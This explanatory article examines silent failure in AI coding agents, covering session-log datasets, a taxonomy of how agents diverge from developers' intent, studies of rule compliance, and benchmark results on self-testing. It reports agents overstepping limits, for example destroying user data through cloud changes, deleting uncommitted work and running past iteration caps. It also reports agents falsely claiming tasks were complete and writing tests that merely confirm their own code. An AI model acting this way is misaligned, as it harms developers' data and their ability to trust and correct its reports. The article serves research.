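# Silent failure in autonomous coding agents, and how often their sessions are abandoned

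## What a coding agent does, and when its failure is silent

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code and run commands, repeating these steps until it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot all work this way. A developer types a request in ordinary language, the agent works on it for seconds or many minutes, and the developer gets back changed files and a short message about them. A session is one continuous exchange of this kind, from the first prompt to the agent's last action.

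Many failures in a session are obvious at once, such as when the program crashes or the agent writes that it could not do the job. A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that comes with no crash, error or admission to alert the developer. It can do more harm than an obvious one, because the developer may build on the result before anyone notices the problem.

Four terms from software work come up throughout the research. A commit is a saved set of changes in a project's history. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that someone must accept before they become part of the project. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the project's code and check that it behaves as expected. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare agents.

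### The loop on one small task

In a hypothetical example, a shop's software exports each month's orders to a spreadsheet for the bookkeeper, and the developer asks an agent to leave out cancelled orders.

The program around the model, often called a harness, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model can reply with text or request a tool. Here it requests a search of the project for the word "export". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The search finds two files. The model reads both, edits one so that the export skips any order whose status is "cancelled", and runs the test suite. One test crashes because an order in the test data has no status, which the new line doesn't handle. The harness returns the error text to the model like any other tool result. The model changes the line to handle a missing status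 and runs the tests again, and all fourteen pass. It then writes that cancelled orders no longer appear in the monthly export and that all tests pass. This message is the work report, the agent's written account of what it did and what it established. The loop ends because the message contains no tool request.

Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code describes the same cycle. In its example, the agent runs some failing tests, reads the files, makes an edit, reruns the tests and reports. Codex uses the same stopping rule. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness keeps calling the model until a reply contains a message for the user and no tool request. Control then returns to the developer, whether the message is a report of finished work or a question.

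The agent decides when it has done enough. GitHub's Copilot documentation page *The agent loop* describes the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop" and the harness as purely mechanical. Copilot emits one signal whenever the loop ends and a second, optional one when the model declares the task fulfilled. In autopilot mode, which is meant for work without a human in the conversation, if the model stops without declaring this, the harness sends it a message saying that the task is not yet marked complete and that it should keep working. This may keep the agent going for longer, but it does not check the work. According to GitHub, Copilot makes no hidden calls to the model to evaluate the work or check whether it is complete.

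A developer can also cap the number of turns a run takes or the money it spends. When a run hits the cap, Claude Code's harness returns an error label and no final report. A run that ends on its own is labeled "success". That label records how the loop ended, so the export run would get it whatever the spreadsheet contained.

### Loud and silent, wrong and unwanted

The export task could fail loudly in several ways. The edited program might fail to build, the run might hit its spending cap, or the agent might report that it could not find the code that makes the spreadsheet. An agent can also stop normally and fail loudly, if it reports what is missing. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that keep building on their own earlier code, separates final reports that name a failing check or a missing feature from those that claim completion and mention no gap. A failed run is silent only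 if its report is of the second kind.

Now suppose that the shop took over its older orders from another system, which spells the status "canceled", with one l. The new line lets those orders through. The test data contain only the newer spelling, so all fourteen tests pass, and the bookkeeper receives a spreadsheet with a few extra rows. The agent's statement about the export is false, even though its statement about the tests is true. This failure is silent because none of the commands the agent ran could have exposed the error.

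Even if the data are clean and the filter works on every order, the result can be wrong, because the bookkeeper needs to see the cancelled orders and the developer only meant to keep them out of the total in the last row. The code then does exactly what the request said but not what the developer meant. Both cases are divergence from intent, a difference between what the agent did and what the developer asked for or meant, whether or not anyone notices it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues made the same distinction in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, where they wrote that a service fails either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The remedies differ, since one old order in the test data would expose the spelling problem, but a test written from the wording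 of the request would pass despite the missing rows. Laprie's slides on the same scheme also divide failures by detectability into signalled and unsignalled ones, which is close to the distinction between loud and silent failures.

Recent studies of agents define "silent" in overlapping but different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of fifty bug-fixing tasks. He counts a "silent semantic failure" when a model submits a patch (a proposed change to the code) on all five attempts and none passes the tests. This is stricter than the definition above because it excludes any task on which even one attempt succeeds, though the other four patches may have looked just as finished. It is looser in another respect, because it counts failed patches even when the agent's message expressed doubts about them.

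*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a period within a run. In its example, an agent must build a website inside a repository, the folder that holds a project and its history. At step 2, the agent runs a command to enter that folder, but the command fails and prints nothing. The agent takes the empty output for success and builds the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message appears at step 23, when the agent tries to stage the finished pages for a commit. If the agent had then told the developer what had happened, the failure would have been loud to the developer, even though the work had appeared healthy for about twenty steps.

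Zhao and colleagues also separate self-revealing failures, which show in the agent's own behaviour, from specification-relative ones, which an observer can recognise only by comparing the work with the requirement it violates. The misspelled orders are a specification-relative failure. The session's log contains a search, an edit, an error and a fix, and nothing in it looks odd to a reader who does not know what the spreadsheet should contain.

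In security research, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" more narrowly, for a failure that defeats the security intent of the task, for instance because the agent left out a required protection. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, studied conversations with AI in general. They call a failure visible if the user noticed and reacted, and invisible if the user did neither. A silent failure can be visible or invisible in this sense. If the developer opens the spreadsheet, spots an old cancelled order and writes back to complain, the failure was silent when the agent delivered the work and became visible with the complaint. The complaint is pushback, which means a message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the agent's work. Much of the research on real sessions depends on counting such messages.

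### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmark runs provide the firmest evidence of whether an agent succeeded. Researchers set a task, let the agent finish, then run hidden tests on the result. Terminal-Bench, which Zhao and colleagues used, gives the agent a written instruction and an isolated computing environment, and scores only the final state of that environment. SWE-bench Verified, the source of Mehta's tasks, consists of real bug reports from open-source projects. Because the result doesn't depend on the agent's report or a developer's attention, a benchmark can catch failures that a developer would have missed.

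Hidden tests can also miss failures, because they check only what the test writers thought of. No developer with unstated preferences is waiting for the result, so work that is correct but unwanted will often pass. The researchers choose the projects and tasks and start the agent themselves, so their results provide little evidence of what people ask agents to do in practice. The models also become outdated quickly. The study by Zhao and colleagues appeared in July 2026, but its failure rates describe models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, in runs collected from May 2025 onward.

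Public session logs record developers doing their own work. They contain the prompts, the agent's tool calls and the developer's replies, so a researcher can see where an agent misread a request and how the mistake was corrected. But the replies are a poor measure of how often agents fail. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a log study by Tang and colleagues that identifies false reports when a developer corrects the agent or pushes back. If the developer overlooked a failure, someone has to examine the code to find it.

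Companies that sell agents see far more sessions than outside researchers do, but they share little of that data. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations. The study reported only aggregates, without prompts, tool input or agent output, and the logs remain unpublished. Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether a given result was right, or recount the sessions under another definition of failure. An aggregate of finished sessions may also mix developers who got what they wanted with others who gave up and closed the window.

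Pull-request records are public and plentiful, and they include a human decision about whether to merge the change into the project. AIDev, for example, is a dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, with the reviews and comments. Richards and colleagues point out that a pull request shows the outcome but not which files the agent read, which commands it ran, or whether it ran the tests and what it did when they failed. Sessions that never led to a pull request are missing from these records. A merge also doesn't prove that the code is right, since a reviewer who did not know about the old spelling would have merged the export change too.

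### How the SWE-chat logs are collected

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of session logs that several later studies of agents in ordinary use rely on. The logs come from Entire, a tool that developers choose to install and switch on. Entire stores a transcript of each agent session on a separate branch of the project, links each stored checkpoint to a commit, and works out which committed lines came from the agent and which from the human. The Stanford researchers search GitHub for public projects with such a branch and download the transcripts. They keep only projects whose licences allow redistribution, and they remove personal details and passwords before release. They use the transcripts to count pushback and the links to commits to estimate how much of the agent's code developers discard. The researchers use language models to label pushback and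 session success, after checking the models against human labels on a sample, but they caution against taking the labels at face value.

The collection's first release, in April 2026, held about 6,000 sessions from 205 projects. The second has data up to 4 September and holds almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects. *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), the SWE-chat project's website, reports an increase of 12,000 sessions. Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 percent in April to 69 percent in September, and one headline result, the share of agent-produced lines that reach a commit, changed by fifteen percentage points between the two releases. Researchers who use these logs therefore need to specify which release they used.

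Neither release is a representative sample of developers. Both cover early adopters of a new tool who work on public projects, and about 16 percent of the sessions in the second release come from Entire's own repository. Richards and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the sample leans toward successful outcomes, because developers must install the tool and commit its checkpoints. Baumann and colleagues concede much of this. When a developer abandons the agent's output entirely, they explain, nobody commits the log and the session never reaches the dataset, so the success rates are probably too high. Not all such sessions are lost, since the website displays one that ended unresolved and without any commit.

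This filter probably removes more loud failures than silent ones. A developer who sees a crash or code too tangled to fix has a reason to discard the work, and the log may be lost with it. But if the developer overlooks the misspelled orders and commits the change, the session enters the collection as ordinary finished work. SWE-chat should therefore undercount abandoned sessions and contain many silent failures that aren't marked as failures.

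Richards and colleagues avoided the need for developers to opt in by using the logs of cloud agents that GitHub makes public on public projects. Their dataset, AgentLogs, contains 363,624 tasks from 40,565 such projects, including runs that ended in an error and pull requests that nobody merged. However, nearly all the runs come from a single agent, Copilot's, and the dataset doesn't include sessions on developers' own machines. A "task" in AgentLogs corresponds roughly to a session in SWE-chat, while a "session" in AgentLogs is one execution of the agent, so the 635,886 sessions in AgentLogs are not directly comparable with the 18,000 in SWE-chat.

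Baumann and colleagues list work that other groups have done with SWE-chat since its first release: two benchmarks that draw on its sessions (SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT), research on code security and agent monitoring, and a study in which the Transluce Docent Team counted misbehaviour. Similar figures from two studies of these logs are weaker support than similar figures from two separate samples, because both studies use the same few hundred projects and lack the same abandoned sessions.

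## Stating the task: how the agent's reading departs from what the developer meant

If the cancelled orders vanish from the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, the developer will probably complain to the agent, and the complaint stays in the session log. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for such complaints. The first release of SWE-chat supplied 5,785 sessions, so the study overlaps with other work on those logs. The remaining 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with an agent as text files inside the project. Most SpecStory sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, while SWE-chat's took place on the command line.

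GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, analysed the sessions in two stages. It first read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of a request in the third, and wrote a short account of every breakdown, with quotations. It then checked whether the quotations supported each account and discarded almost half of the 29,896 accounts, leaving 16,118 episodes. The most common fault, in 36 percent of the discarded accounts, was a claim that the agent hadn't done something it might have done outside the recorded chat. Many others contained criticism of behaviour that the developer never objected to. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93 percent as genuine, giving the study its precision of 0.93.

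The study counts an episode only if the developer pushed back, so it excludes failures that the developer missed or fixed without comment. Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to object when an agent breaks a rule or oversteps, but may quietly fix a small bug themselves. Their figures therefore describe what developers complain about, which may differ from what agents most often get wrong.

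### Seven forms of divergence

Tang and colleagues sort the episodes into seven forms, with a remainder of 0.34 percent that fits none of them.

| Form | All episodes | In editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
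| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Execution error | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an episode can have more than one label, and about 30 percent have two. If a developer wants a task marked as done only after a certain file exists, and the agent marks it as done without the file, the agent has both broken a constraint and misreported its work. More than a quarter of the misreporting episodes also involve a broken constraint.

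Broken constraints range from irritating to destructive. Some agents ignored requests to stop asking for confirmation, even after repeated complaints. In another case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In the most serious example, a developer wanted users to log in without passwords, and the agent repeatedly changed the configuration of the cloud service that held the user accounts. The developer reported that this destroyed existing user data. A later plan would have deleted the accounts again. This is a slightly odd example of an explicit constraint because, according to the study's summary, the agent should have inferred the constraint from the data loss.

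When an agent misreads what a developer meant, the request usually had more than one reasonable meaning. One developer asked whether a page of trending memes could be paginated. The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page, and described it as pagination. The developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

Inaccurate self-reporting can be harder to spot, because the developer may have nothing else to go on. In one session the developer asked for an item-by-item check that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because the database lacked the necessary column. (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines such reports in detail.)

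Faulty code means that the agent attempted the right task but got it wrong. One agent, asked for more thorough tests, added a test that expected a function to return the year 1961. The function returned 1936, and the test suite failed. A wrong diagnosis means that the agent misjudged the state of the project. One developer pasted build errors that named specific files, and the agent replied that those files did not exist and blamed an outdated cache. The next build failed with errors in the same files.

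Overreach often starts with a question. A developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape format, and the agent took this as a complaint and changed the document's aspect ratio. The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. About 39 percent of overreach episodes, like this one, also involve misread intent. Execution errors, such as joining two commands with a symbol that the developer's command shell did not accept, are simpler. The shell usually reports them at once, so few go unnoticed for long.

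Agents do not necessarily write far more code than a task needs. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compares agents' patches with developers' own fixes for the same bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09, and by the study's measure the agents' code was needed slightly more often than the developers'. However, these tasks come with a written bug report, which leaves less doubt that the person wants a change than a question about a slide does.

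### Why the agent departs from the request

The causes are harder to establish than the forms, so the figures for causes are rough. When two of the researchers assigned causes to the same 100 episodes, they agreed on 65 percent. GPT-5.4 matched their final labels on 72 percent.

Underspecified requests account for 15.36 percent of episodes, and for 44 percent of those with misread intent. In the pagination case, the request could have meant either page buttons or infinite scroll. The agent chose one, built it and described the result using the developer's own word, so its message didn't show that it had made a choice. The developer found out that the agent had guessed only by using the page. Each step was reasonable on its own, which may be why the agent has trouble catching such mistakes.

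In another 11.11 percent, the agent acted before it had read enough of the project. The faulty year test is an example, because the agent wrote an expected value that didn't match what the function did. The same problem also caused 41 percent of wrong diagnoses, where the agent settles early on a plausible explanation and treats it as established.

Lost context, where the agent fails to carry forward something the developer settled earlier in the conversation, accounts for 4.30 percent. For instance, the agent may return to an old visual style or delete a file the developer had asked to keep. In 2.44 percent, the agent follows its default instead of a rule the developer stated. A developer may rule out checks for unusual input by asking for a minimal script, but the agent adds them anyway. Such checks are generally good practice, but in this case the data have already been validated.

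In the largest group, 36.49 percent of episodes, the agent received clear instructions and did not follow them. Tang and colleagues use this label only when none of the more specific causes fits, so it explains little about what went wrong inside the agent. They could not determine a cause for another 26.85 percent. In a further 9.47 percent, labeled "scope overreach", the agent knew what the developer had asked for and did more. That label is close to a restatement of the form. Roughly seven-tenths of the episodes therefore have no real explanation in the logs.

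Developers can therefore solve only part of the problem by wording requests better. If underspecified requests cause about 15 percent of the visible trouble, specifying them perfectly would remove that part and perhaps some of the overreach. It would do much less to stop agents from departing from instructions that were already clear.

### What the failures cost, and whether they are becoming rarer

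Most of the episodes look fairly harmless. Tang and colleagues found that 90.50 percent did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort or reducing their trust, while 8.44 percent did easily reversible damage to the project or its surroundings. Eleven episodes, or 0.07 percent, did damage that was hard to undo. In one of these, the agent finalised a release without confirmation, and in another it rewrote the project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

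I would not rely on the exact figures, including to plan for losses. Of all the labels, GPT-5.4 did worst on severity, matching the experts in 64 percent of cases. The missing database column is classed as only lost effort or trust, although it left a feature broken after the agent had said it was finished.

A resolution is visible in 9.33 percent of episodes. The rest may have ended well or badly, since developers report failures more readily than they confirm that a fix worked. Among the 1,504 resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49 percent, the developer took over in 5.52 percent and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99 percent. The first figure is high partly because the study selected episodes that contained a complaint, so mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone objected had little chance of entering the sample. The figures therefore do not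 show how often agents catch their own errors.

The trend also seems encouraging, as the rate of episodes fell each month by roughly eight per thousand user messages between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up less. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward code that passes tests, because following a developer's rules and reporting honestly are harder to measure.

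Part of the decline could come from a change in the sample. Command-line sessions have 0.051 episodes per user message, against 0.132 in editors, and are concentrated in the later months, so a higher proportion of them would lower the average even if neither kind of session had improved. The same shift makes the changes in share harder to interpret. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both settings, but the rise in the share of misreporting was not statistically significant in either. Because the total rate of episodes fell, a larger share of misreporting does not necessarily mean that agents misreport their work more often.

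Failures therefore seem mostly harmless and are becoming less common. Tang and colleagues attribute the harmlessness to developers, who notice mistakes and correct them before they spread. Developers can do this when they watch each edit in an editor, but it is harder when they hand over a larger task and return later. Comparing command-line and editor sessions gives some support to this. Where the agent did damage, it affected other parts of the project in 31.03 percent of command-line cases, compared with 12.70 percent in editors, and systems outside the project in 7.82 percent, compared with 1.60 percent.

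I find their reply persuasive, but the comparison is imperfect because the two groups also differ in their agents and tasks. When Tang and colleagues compared editor and command-line sessions within SpecStory alone, the differences in form were smaller but in the same direction. The lower rate of complaints on the command line may mean that agents make fewer mistakes there, or that developers who delegate more notice fewer of them.

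Episodes also tend to recur from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode, the chance of another in the next session of the same project was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. Execution errors recurred most strongly, at about four times the rate expected by chance. One likely reason is that the cause, such as an unusual command shell, is still there in the next session. Some projects are also harder than others, and some developers complain more. Either difference would produce the same pattern even if one session had no effect on the next.

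### What a request should state

The forms of failure suggest that a request should state the scope of the work, the changes the agent must not make, and the conditions under which the developer will accept the result. For the export, a fuller request might read: "Leave cancelled orders out of the total in the last row, but keep their rows. Change only the export code, and do not touch the order records or the existing tests. The March file should still have 212 rows, and its total should match the bookkeeper's."

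Stating the scope guards mainly against overreach. Scope includes whether the developer wants a change at all, and "explain this, but don't edit anything yet" would have been enough for the slide. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating the scope by giving agents harmless tasks and counting unauthorised actions, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took such actions in none of the runs whose prompt stated the scope, and in 17.1 percent of the matching runs without that statement. For other combinations of agent and model, removing the statement raised the rate by about 12 to 17 percentage points.

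Qu and colleagues present this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that follows a written declaration has not shown that it can infer the boundary on its own. But the result is good news for developers, since one extra statement in the prompt made a large difference.

Forbidden changes belong in the request because an agent can otherwise treat them as reasonable ways to reach the goal. The developer also needs to check for them afterwards, since broken constraints are the most common complaint. An acceptance condition addresses misread intent, and it works best when it describes something the developer can observe. For example, "Clicking Next shows items 21 to 40" rules out infinite scroll, which "add pagination" would allow. In the export request, the bookkeeper's total might also expose the misspelled orders, because it doesn't depend on the agent's filter, provided the chosen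 month includes any from the old system. This advice follows from Tang and colleagues' categories, but they did not test requests written this way.

### Whether written rules help

Many developers put standing instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session, so that they don't have to repeat the same rules. Tests in 2026 found that these files had little effect on whether the code was correct, but a clearer effect on how the agent worked.

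Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files for agents. These files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. Files generated by a language model had no significant effect either, and they increased costs by 20 percent or more. Yet the agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for specifying unusual practices, but not for giving an overview of the project.

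A smaller experiment had similar results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex with and without a file of project instructions. Claude Code passed the hidden tests in 53.3 percent of runs without the file and 55.6 percent with the full file in its prompt, while Codex's pass rate fell from 58.8 to 56.9 percent. In one project, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full suite less often when given the file. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment was probably too small to detect any but a large effect on correctness.

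Khatri inspected runs that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one run, the tests required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. If the request did not say when to renew the token, I would attribute the failed run to the request as much as to the agent's lack of skill.

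Neither experiment shows that writing down the developer's intent is useless. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model write a detailed description of each task, including the expected behaviour and a specification, so little was left for the instruction file to clarify. Hidden tests would also miss many of the preferences in such files, so a file could make an agent's work much more acceptable to its developer without changing the score.

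Tang and colleagues can use session logs to count the constraints that agents broke, but not the ones they followed without comment. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance directly, checking 256 rules one at a time across 60 coding tasks. The 12 models tested followed between 72.1 and 85.9 percent of the applicable rules. Some of this compliance was coincidental, because a rule may ask for what the model would have done anyway. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed the models' defaults. This fits the cases in which an agent's habits override a stated preference, but suggests that defaults explain only part of the non-compliance.

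The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model took part in 86.8 percent of the verdicts and a different judge often disagreed with it. The gap on rules that opposed defaults also appeared among rules a program could check without a model, where it averaged 13 points. In about 77 percent of all failures, the agent didn't do something it should have done. This is mostly because the benchmark contained more rules requiring the agent to do something, since the agents broke prohibitions and upper limits almost as often when those applied.

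The layout of an instruction file seems to matter less than developers assume. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) asked Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with a short marker comment, and varied the file around that instruction in 1,650 sessions. McMillan found no detectable difference in adherence from changing the file's length (from 25 to 500 lines), moving the rule within the file, splitting the instructions across files, or adding a rule that contradicted the first.

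The odds that the agent followed a rule fell by about 5.6 percent with each further function it wrote in a session. The decline was uneven and depended on the task, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis, so it needs confirmation. It suggests that a developer who checks only the first function may overestimate how well the agent followed a rule. The version of Claude Code in these tests loaded CLAUDE.md automatically but not AGENTS.md, so the agent would not have read a rule in AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md pointed to it.

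Agents are much worse at following rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) examines how four agents follow the rules that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. Without reminders, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Reminders and quotations from the policy made three of the four agents more likely to disclose that AI had written the code. But when the rule required the agent to refuse the work, three agents had a compliance rate of zero percent even when the prohibition was quoted word for word, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, reached only 10 percent. None of the agents ever handed the work over to a person when the rule required it. Agents may be poor at judging when not to start a task because they are built to finish tasks.

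How often an agent oversteps also depends heavily on the task. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated limits on creating files in 79 percent of cases in one group of tasks, but in 2 percent and about 5 percent of cases in two others. A developer who sees an agent follow a rule in one kind of work therefore can't safely assume it will follow that rule in another.

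The software around the model can enforce the limits that really matter. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes two similar systems in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. The first system capped the number of iterations and blocked edits to protected files. The second, built on Claude Code, had its rules only in the prompt, and one of its phases ran for 67 iterations despite a limit of 30. Likewise, in the case of the deleted user accounts, an agent without permission to change the live service could only have proposed the damaging change.

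### Whether clarifying questions help

A developer can't list every preference in advance, so it may help if the agent asks questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by deliberately removing information from SWE-bench Verified tasks and letting models question a simulated user. Performance improved by up to 74 percent over runs without questions. Ordinary requests would probably benefit less, because that figure is the best case and comes from tasks made underspecified on purpose.

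Some developers in the session logs told an agent to stop asking for confirmation and grew annoyed when it continued. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to ask. The method generates programs for different possible answers, runs them, and keeps a question only if the programs behave differently. For example, it would keep "Page buttons or infinite scroll?" but drop a question about the name of an internal variable. On a benchmark of unclear programming problems, it identified the important questions better than the alternatives did with all four agents tested.

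The timing of questions matters too, because an autonomous agent may work for a long time with nobody there to answer. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes asked a question instead of writing code, although the program was running in a mode where nobody could answer, and those sessions produced nothing to score. An agent can avoid this by asking at the start, while the developer is still present.

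*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around early questions. Its 100 tasks are based on real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client. One copy of the agent then built the software without further help, while another answered questions about what the client wanted. The original conversations between clients and freelancers support asking early. On average, 69 percent of the requirements that emerged only after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

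Across the nine models tested, those that understood the requirements better also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89. This doesn't prove that the questions caused the success, because a stronger model is likely to be better at both. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5 percent on the questions about requirements, but its software passed all the acceptance tests on only 67 of the 100 tasks.

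## Testing the result: why a finished run with passing tests can still be wrong

Suppose again that the developer wants cancelled orders left out of the total but kept in the spreadsheet, and the agent deletes their rows. It then writes a test with two paid orders and one cancelled order that checks whether the spreadsheet ends up with two rows, and the test passes. The agent based both the code and the test on the same misreading of the request, so the passing test shows that the code does what the agent intended, but not whether the developer wanted that.

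A self-test is a test that the agent writes or chooses to check its own work. Self-tests are good at catching slips, such as the failure to handle an order without a status, which crashed the first version of the export. They rarely catch a misread request, because the agent usually repeats the misreading in both the code and the test. Researchers therefore judge the work with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see.

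### How tests and code come to agree

When a test the agent wrote fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and it may choose wrongly. In one run from *Multi-step SWE*, an agent building mail software reversed the arguments of a command that moves messages. It did this to match a test it had written, even though the published standard in its workspace gave the correct order.

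*TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of a system that writes code and tests side by side, found that in most failures the code passed the system's own tests but failed the project's. The system revises its code in response to its own tests, so it won't detect a defect that none of them exercises, however many rounds it runs.

Adding more self-tests may not help. For *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote verifiers, programs that judge whether a solution to a task is correct. Some verifiers imposed conditions that the task didn't justify, such as limits on where in the project a solution could make changes. For eight of the 16 such verifiers the study examined, the agents' self-tests used only solutions that already met these conditions, which it calls "confirmatory self-testing". Testing with deliberately wrong solutions didn't expose the problem either, because a verifier can reject a wrong solution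 for a bad reason.

A developer might instead have a model write the tests from the request alone, before any code exists. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests this way. Their test suites accepted the correct human-written code in only 30 to 56 percent of cases, so a failing result often meant that the suite was wrong. The suites rejected between 13 and 84 percent of wrong versions of the same software, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5's suites had the lowest rejection rate and were also the most likely to accept correct code. These rejection rates come from only 7 to 20 projects per model, and the plausible range for Fable 5 is 1 to 29 percent.

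### Fifty bugs, five attempts each

In a March 2026 study, Mehta measured how often work that looks finished fails hidden tests. He used fifty SWE-bench Verified tasks, ten from each of five Python projects, and ran each model 250 times. A run counts as submitted if the agent hands in any patch, and as resolved if the patch passes the project's tests.

| Model | Runs submitted | Runs resolved | Tasks with five patches, none correct | Silent semantic failure rate |
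|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and fixed the bug in 44 percent of them. Gemini submitted the fewest patches, since most of its failed runs produced none, but it fixed more bugs than GPT-5. Ranking the two models only by whether their runs finished would wrongly put GPT-5 first.

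The last column gives the share of a model's unresolved runs that come from tasks with five wrong patches:

silent semantic failure rate = (number of such tasks × 5) ÷ (all unresolved runs)

GPT-5 left about 139 of its 250 runs unresolved. It had 19 such tasks, which account for 95 of those runs, or roughly 68 percent. The other 44 came from tasks that GPT-5 solved on at least one other attempt.

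Counting every wrong patch raises the share of failures that looked like finished work to 100 percent for GPT-5, about 91 percent for Claude and roughly 40 percent for Gemini. The narrower formula suits Mehta's own question of whether agents repeat the same mistake.

Mehta overstates the similarity of wrong patches for the same task when he describes them as nearly identical. On a scale where identical texts score 1, their average overlap ranged from 0.18 for Claude to 0.39 for Gemini. Patches for unrelated tasks scored 0.01, but that is a weak comparison because any two attempts at the same bug will share some lines. The average similarity of each model's patches over all fifty tasks was about as high, from 0.13 to 0.42. If he computed both sets of figures the same way, the agents repeated themselves about as much when they were right as when they were wrong.

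In one task, Astropy, a library for astronomers, was silently converting a certain kind of table column, and the correct fix was to delete the few lines responsible. Claude misread the task as adding a warning about a future change while keeping the old behaviour. It spent 30 to 50 steps on each of five runs, submitted a solution in all five, and never passed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps. All five attempts by each model were wrong, so a developer who reran either one and took agreement between the attempts as reassurance would have been misled.

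Mehta tried two prompts that might have prevented such errors. The first required the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing anything. Success rates barely changed, from 65.2 to 64.8 percent for Claude and from 44.4 to 46.0 percent for GPT-5. The second required GPT-5 to write and run a failing test first, and its success rate went from 44.4 to 44.0 percent. The number of tasks on which all five of its patches failed dropped from 19 to 16, but the average run grew from 10.5 to 17.2 steps. Results improved slightly in three projects and got worse in two. Writing the test first doesn't help much if the agent is already wrong about what the test should check.

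Finally, he tested whether the agents would leave correct code alone. He applied the correct fix to ten tasks in advance, then gave the agents the original bug reports. Each model submitted a patch in 60 to 90 percent of its 50 runs. Only GPT-5 often concluded that no change was needed, doing so in 40 percent of its runs. Any non-empty patch counted as a mistake, so merely adding a test for the repaired bug would presumably have counted too. The bug reports were also deliberately misleading. Still, developers do forward outdated reports, and an agent that edits correct code in response can introduce a new fault that nobody has a reason to look for.

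All four models are now old. Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, GPT-5 in August, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Their success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents perform, although newer models show the same pattern in the studies below.

### When the hidden tests are at fault

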